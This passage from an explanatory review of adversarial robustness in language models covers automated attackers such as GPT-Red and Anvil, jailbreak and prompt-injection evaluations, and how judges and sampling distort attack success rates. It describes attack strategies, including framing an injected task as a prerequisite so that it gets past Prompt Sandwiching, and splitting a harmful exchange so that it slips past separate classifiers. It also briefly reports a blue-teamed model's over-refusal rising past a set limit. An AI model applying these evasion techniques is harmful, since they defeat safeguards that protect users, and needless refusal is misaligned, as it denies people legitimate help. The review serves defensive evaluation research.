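The bottom row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the others from the paper. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 only on the less successful half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the more successful half for testing. It also withheld whole sets of tasks from training, including all agentic coding. The tests are deliberately hard, and OpenAI warns that grading mistakes keep any model from a perfect score. Still, the results show that the 0.05% figure doesn't describe GPT-5.6's general resistance to injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show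 Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) draws the same distinction between direct injections and those that reach an agent through outside content.

The 0.05% is also an average over attempts, whereas the 84% for GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which it found a working attack, so the two figures don't show a fall from 84% to 0.05%. The share of scenarios matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

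It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways. A version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks would allow a direct comparison, but OpenAI hasn't published one. The controlled experiments with smaller defenders make it likely that training against a learning attacker contributed a good deal.

### Jailbreaks got less of the training

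GPT-Red's training also included jailbreaks. The attacker tried to steer a conversation, over one or more turns, towards help that OpenAI's policies forbid. A judge scored the answer by how close it came to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tried to raise this score, and the defender tried to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. Unlike the rewards in Self-RedTeam, this scoring doesn't penalise a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part.

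OpenAI rejected attacks in which the user supplied the forbidden material and asked only for something like a translation, because they would learn nothing new from the answer. It also rejected conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images than on text injections. The system card is consistent with this. In tests without the released product's filters, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 against difficult jailbreaks from OpenAI's own testers, while resistance to prompt injection improved a great deal over the same period. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional because it is still changing the test.

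This difference suggests that a model trained by self-play learns to resist the kinds of attack its opponent practises, but gains little resistance to other kinds. OpenAI has yet to try self-play on jailbreaks at the same scale, so it may still work against them. But jailbreaks may be harder to train on. A program can often check whether an injection made the model reveal a secret number, but judging whether an answer would really help someone do harm takes another model, which can be wrong.

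OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. That is about 5,500 times the computation of the R2D2 training run. OpenAI ran the search to test GPT-5.6's safeguards before release, and says it used the results to fix gaps in them. The safeguards include classifiers as well as the model itself.

### When an expensive attacker is efficient

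GPT-Red is inefficient by the usual measure. OpenAI used roughly as much computation to train it as for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and describes this as the largest documented safety training run. CAT, by contrast, has no trained attacker and needs a couple of dozen GPU passes to produce an attack.

The comparison changes if many models can use the same attacker. The cost of protecting each model is then

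$$C_{\text{model}} = \frac{C_{\text{attacker}}}{K} + C_{\text{generate}} + C_{\text{train}}$$

where C_attacker is the cost of training the attacker, K the number of models that use it, C_generate the cost of producing attacks for one model and C_train the cost of training on them. Suppose the attacker costs 100 units and then produces a model's attacks for 2, while a new search for each model would cost 30 (the numbers are invented). After three models, the trained attacker has cost 106 units and the separate searches 90. After four, the totals are 108 and 120, so the attacker has paid for itself.

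CAT can't reuse its attacks, because each shift of the embeddings fits only one version of one model. GPT-Red's attacks are text, images or files, and they can work on models other than the one it trained against. When OpenAI replayed stored attacks on GPT-5 models that hadn't been part of the training, the attacks still worked, succeeding up to almost twice as often on the older models. The same attacker can also test models after training, so it doesn't have to be trained separately for that purpose.

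But an attacker becomes less useful as defenders learn to resist it. OpenAI has trained a stronger one for each recent release, so K may be small. It also started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, rather than from the previous attacker, so each new attacker may have to relearn much of what the previous one learned. OpenAI hopes that more robust models will in turn train better attackers, which would improve the attacks but not necessarily lower their cost.

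OpenAI reports GPT-Red's compute only relative to its other training runs, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much robustness it gained per GPU-hour. Attacking the embeddings would have taken less compute, but it might not have been a real alternative, because such attacks worked poorly against prompt injection in the SecPO experiments.

### Automated attackers at Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic announced Anvil, a system built on Claude that searches for ways around the safeguards on its models. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives results in three fields. In biosecurity, Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of the 24 combinations tested and equally serious ones in the other. In cybersecurity, it bypassed the safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model, taking between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours. In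 information security, it needed 435 requests to find the first substantial leak of a model's private reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

Human testers can take a long time to find jailbreaks. In one programme that paid people to find flaws in a biosecurity classifier, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a serious jailbreak for only one of the eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

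These results show that Anvil is good at finding attacks, but not that Anthropic used them to train Claude. Much of what Anvil attacks is a layer of protection separate from Claude itself. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5's classifiers as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that an automated system at Anthropic found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours.

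A developer can respond to a successful attack by retraining a classifier without changing the main model. Anthropic has done something similar by redesigning its classifiers. An earlier version evaluated the user's prompt and the model's answer separately, so an attacker could split a dangerous exchange into a prompt and an answer that each looked harmless. A newer version evaluates the answer together with the prompt. Such changes can make the whole product much harder to jailbreak without making the model itself more robust.

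Anthropic has also directly trained Claude to resist attacks. OpenAI's paper cites the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for resisting malicious inputs. The paper groups this work with other training on attacks from people, prompted models or real use, and contrasts it with training against an attacker that learns.

Skye and Eam (2026) report that Anvil also helps to design better safeguards. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, they tried automating only the defence. They started with a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed, and gave an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours and one GPU to make it safe again. The agent wrote example conversations, fine-tuned the model on them, checked the scores and repeated the process. On questions held back for the final test, harmful answers fell from 71%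 to 0.2%, compared with 3.9% for Google's official version. Over-refusal rose from zero to 7.2%, compared with 2.3% for the official version, and exceeded the limit of five percentage points that Skye and Eam had set. Neither the training nor the test included an attacker that adapted to the model, so the result shows how quickly an agent can restore ordinary refusals, but not whether those refusals would withstand a system like Anvil.

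## Measuring whether a trained model resists attack

A failed attack does not show that a model would resist attacks nobody tried, so published attack success rates usually make a model look safer than it is. These rates also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Published results differ on which of two hardened models resists PAIR better, and on whether another model's worst-case attack success rate is 15% or 77%.

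### What a low success rate shows

Let s_a(x) be 1 if attack a obtains a harmful answer to request x, and 0 if it doesn't. For n requests and a set of attacks A, the worst-case attack success rate is

$$W(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{a \in A}\, s_a(x_i)$$

Adding an attack to A can raise this rate but never lower it. Security depends on the rate over every attack someone could carry out, and no test includes them all. If the judge makes no mistakes, the true rate is therefore at least as high as the measured one. OpenAI's 0.05% for GPT-5.6, for instance, covers only direct injections written by GPT-Red.

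*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes this in terms of bounds. An attack gives a lower bound on how badly a model can fail. An upper bound requires a certificate, a mathematical proof covering every permitted attack. Researchers have produced certificates for small image classifiers, but most of the methods either don't scale to large datasets or add a lot of computation. Language models are bigger and their inputs are harder to describe, so in practice developers have only the lower bound.

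Searching for attacks directly against the model being tested can miss prompts that work on it. In *MIXAT*, prompts that PAIR generated against R2D2 succeeded on 7.5% of requests, but prompts it generated against the CAT version of Zephyr succeeded on 20% when used on R2D2. With TAP, prompts generated against R2D2 succeeded on 15% of requests, and those generated against the undefended Zephyr succeeded on 25% when used on R2D2.

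### Adaptive evaluation

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works, changes the attack to get around it and has plenty of computation available. This is a stricter test than running GCG or PAIR with default settings, because those attacks search for weaknesses in a particular model but haven't been redesigned for its defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues used existing kinds of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, a genetic search guided by a language model, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence they chose the method they thought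 most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand to rule out scoring errors.

Prompt Sandwiching shows how a defence can pass a fixed test and fail an adaptive one. It repeats the user's task after any untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. A fixed set of injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence and a similar one, but the adaptive genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step that the model had to complete before the user's task, so reminding the model of the user's task didn't help.

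Automated attack search has also broken Meta-SecAlign. Like StruQ and circuit breakers, Meta-SecAlign trains on existing attacks and doesn't search for new ones as the model changes, so the results for these three defences don't directly show how CAT, MixAT or DAT would hold up. They do show that low attack success rates in a defence's own paper are weak evidence, and the tests of CAT, MixAT and DAT mostly used standard attacks.

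Nasr and colleagues disregard how much computation an attack needs, arguing that a defence isn't secure if a day's work on a GPU cluster can break it. That is reasonable if one successful attack does serious damage. But a defence that makes each attack require a hundred times more computation may still be worth having, and a success rate above 90% doesn't measure that increase.

### R2D2 and CAT against PAIR

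Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against the CAT version of Zephyr. *MIXAT* gives 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT, which reverses the ranking. Other figures in the same two papers add to the confusion:

| Test with PAIR | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues, main text | 40% | 10% |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, results table | 60% | 10% |
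| *MIXAT*, main results | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| *MIXAT*, two further runs | not reported | 17.5% and 5% |
| *MIXAT*, 240 requests | not reported | 20.8% |
| *MIXAT*, harmful requests from XSTest | 87.5% | 0% |

The two main tests both used the released R2D2 model and 40 requests from the start of HarmBench's test set, although *MIXAT* skipped requests for copyrighted text. Both also appear to have used HarmBench's own classifier as the final judge. Because so much was the same, the causes must lie mostly elsewhere.

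Chance alone could explain the CAT figures. PAIR's prompts differ from run to run, and three runs against the same CAT model gave 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. The 10% that Xhonneux and colleagues found is within that range. The larger test suggests that 42.5% was unusually high.

The difference between R2D2's rates of 7.5% and 40% is harder to explain because neither paper reports repeated runs. It is no larger than the difference between the highest and lowest runs on CAT, so chance could explain it too. Chance is a less likely explanation if the correct figure is the 60% in the results table rather than 40%.

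The chat template may also have contributed. *MIXAT* used it for everything except its main multiple-choice tests. Xhonneux and colleagues write that only MT-Bench and Harmless used the template, though they may have been referring only to their tests of usefulness. If they ran PAIR without the template, R2D2 probably refused less often, which would have raised its attack success rate. This is an inference, and it doesn't explain why CAT's rate moved in the opposite direction.

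The attacks may also have differed in strength. *MIXAT* gave PAIR 20 parallel attempts of three steps each, while Xhonneux and colleagues list no settings for it. Against the undefended Zephyr, PAIR succeeded on 97.5% of requests in *MIXAT* and 87.5% in the earlier paper, which suggests that *MIXAT* used a stronger attack. That would help explain why CAT's rate was higher in *MIXAT*, but not why R2D2's was lower. Numerical precision also affects the results. In a separate *MIXAT* experiment, storing a CAT model's weights at 4 bits during the test lowered PAIR's success from 75% to 65%.

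The choice of requests made the largest difference. When *MIXAT* took its harmful requests from XSTest instead of HarmBench, R2D2's rate rose from 7.5% to 87.5% and CAT's fell from 42.5% to 0%. R2D2 had learned to refuse commands phrased like those in HarmBench, but many of XSTest's requests are questions, and its refusals may not have extended to them. Neither paper's ranking of the two models is reliable beyond the requests it tested.

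### A worst-case rate of 15% or 77%

The other disagreement is easier to trace. It concerns Llama3-8B after training with MixAT and GCG:

| | *MIXAT* | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 40 from HarmBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier | StrongREJECT |
| Direct requests | 0% | 1% |
| GCG | 2.5% | 4% |
| PAIR | 7.5% | 3% |
| TAP | 5% | not tested |
| PAP, AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks | 0% each | not tested |
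| Best-of-N | not tested | 2% |
| Inpainting | not tested | 77% |
| Worst case | 15% | 77% |

The two groups' results differ by at most 4.5 percentage points on the attacks that both ran, even though they used different requests and judges. The gap between their worst-case results comes from inpainting. The 15% figure was accurate for seven kinds of attack but became a poor estimate of the worst case when an eighth appeared.

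It is uncertain how many of the 77% were real successes. Inpainting made 1,024 attempts per request, so even rare mistakes by the judge could affect the figure.

### How often automated judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human raters. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 requests from HarmBench. They kept only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

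By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. (The percentages printed beside the counts are swapped.) The researchers then gave four other judges a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. HarmBench's classifier, the judge in many experiments on adversarial training, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

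These figures come from a test that left out every answer StrongREJECT had considered safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. They therefore don't mean that judges are close to guessing on everything a model writes. The omission also explains why HarmBench's classifier could agree with people 93% of the time in its original test and do so badly here. Because of it, the study can't measure how often StrongREJECT misses harmful answers. Xhonneux and colleagues found such misses with HarmBench's classifier, so judges' errors can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

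Using several judges has limited benefit. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When three judges had all misclassified an answer, the fourth usually had too. Limiting the test to the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, which is still poor.

A simple correction is to multiply the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. If each had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five would have a 71% chance of including at least one harmful answer. A judge may make the same mistake about all five, so that chance could be lower.

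### Repeated sampling

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so an attacker can send the same prompt many times. Suppose each attempt produces a harmful answer with probability p, and the judge wrongly flags a safe answer with probability f. If the judge never misses a harmful answer and the attempts are independent, the chance of a reported success within n attempts is

$$1 - \big[(1-p)(1-f)\big]^n$$

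If the judge is perfect and a model complies with any request with probability p = 1% on each attempt, its attack success rate is 1% after one try and 63% after 100. Another model might always comply with one request in a hundred and never with the rest, which gives it a rate of 1% no matter how many tries are made. A test that samples one answer per request can't distinguish these two models.

*MIXAT* shows part of this effect in Llama3-8B hardened with MixAT training. The researchers sampled ten answers to each GCG prompt. Making the sampling more random hardly changed the average attack success rate, but it raised the share of requests for which at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

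Kapoor and colleagues calculate the total probability of harmful continuations, a measure that depends less on luck. They also used it to guide a search for attacks. Together, this search and an ordinary judge-guided one succeeded on substantially more requests than either did alone. Their method still needs a judge to label the continuations, so it doesn't remove judging errors.

Those errors accumulate across attempts, as real successes do. If a model never gave a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, an attack with 1,024 attempts per request would appear to succeed on 64% of requests. Judge errors can't fully explain inpainting's 77%, because the direct attack and Best-of-N made almost as many attempts in the tests by Hu and colleagues, with the same judge, and hardly ever appeared to succeed.

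However, the judge could make more mistakes on answers to inpainting prompts. A generated prompt may be milder than the original request, and the model's answer might then sound relevant without being harmful. This is a guess, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers neither inpainting nor adversarially trained models. People would have to label the flagged answers to test it.

### An outside test of three Claude models

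Most tests of hardened models come from the people who trained them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports an outside test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, could send prompts and read the replies but had no access to the weights.

The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Open models without refusals wrote the attacks. An automatic scorer flagged possible successes, and five judge models from different companies reviewed them. A success counted only if at least four of the five judges confirmed it. All three tested models were attacked with TAP, which adapts its prompts to the model's replies, and PAP, which uses a single persuasive rewording of the request.

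| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The pooled figures are averages over attempts, not worst-case rates. An attacker who tried both methods on every request would succeed on 8.5% to 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% to 5.4% against Fable 5, and 8.8% to 16.4% against Fable 5.1, depending on how often both methods worked on the same request.

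Much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from empty replies. When it did return text, TAP succeeded against it about as often as against Opus 4.8. Some of the empty replies may come from Anthropic's separate classifiers, in which case the test measures the whole product, not just the model. Persuasion attacks succeeded at different rates against the three models even when all three returned text. Fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates almost never worked, with success rates of 0.17% against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5.

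The absolute rates depend a lot on the judging rule. For Opus 4.8, the pooled rate would be 10.39% if one judge's vote were enough and 1.37% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate if one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 had the highest under the stricter rules.

Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacking model than the other two did, so its weaker result may partly reflect a stronger attacker. Franco considers the direction of the difference more reliable than its size. Humans did not check the judges' decisions on a large scale for any of the rates, and the judges never reviewed successes that the first scorer missed. The attacks were standard, and TAP searched only three levels deep, so a patient attacker who studied these models would probably succeed more often.

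Franco found that heavily tested models still fail under modest automated attacks and that a newer version can be easier to persuade. The study can't show which training method is responsible, because it compared finished products that differ in many ways and included no version of any of them that lacked only adversarial training.

### Simpler and more measurable tests

Schwinn and colleagues argue that jailbreak research is repeating the history of work on image classifiers, where later tests broke many published defences, often with attacks that already existed. They blame vague goals, tests that other groups can't repeat, and a preference for breaking famous closed models over comparable work on open ones.

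The vagueness comes partly from mixing the question of what a model should refuse with the question of whether an attack can change what it does. HarmBench, for example, includes requests for copyrighted text. Some developers never trained their models to refuse these requests, so failing to refuse them is weak evidence about resistance to attack, but it still counts towards the overall score.

Some researchers propose splitting the problem into measurable parts and testing each type of harm separately. They also want more work on open models, along with shared benchmarks and public leaderboards so that groups use the same settings. An attack's success is much easier to judge when its goal is narrow, such as making a model print a fixed word.

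A model can do well on a simple test and still be unsafe. Schwinn and colleagues accept that broad assessments remain important and present their proposal as an addition to them, though they don't expect any single paper to cover everything. Open models also can't fully stand in for commercial products, because a product's classifiers may stop attacks that the model itself would not.

Fixed benchmarks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues criticise the reuse of old attack prompts for this reason, and a leaderboard based on such prompts would have ranked the Prompt Sandwiching defence highly. People also find attacks that automated methods miss, but evaluators cannot reproduce their creativity on demand.

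The two positions are compatible if a benchmark fixes the requests, the attacker's access and budget, and the rule for success, but leaves the choice of attack open. Nasr and colleagues did something close to this by largely keeping each defence's original test and changing the attack, so the contrast with the original near-zero success rates is convincing. Such a benchmark would also have removed several possible causes of the disagreement over R2D2 and CAT. It would still need several runs of each attack, since three runs of PAIR on one unchanged model gave success rates from 5% to 42.5%.
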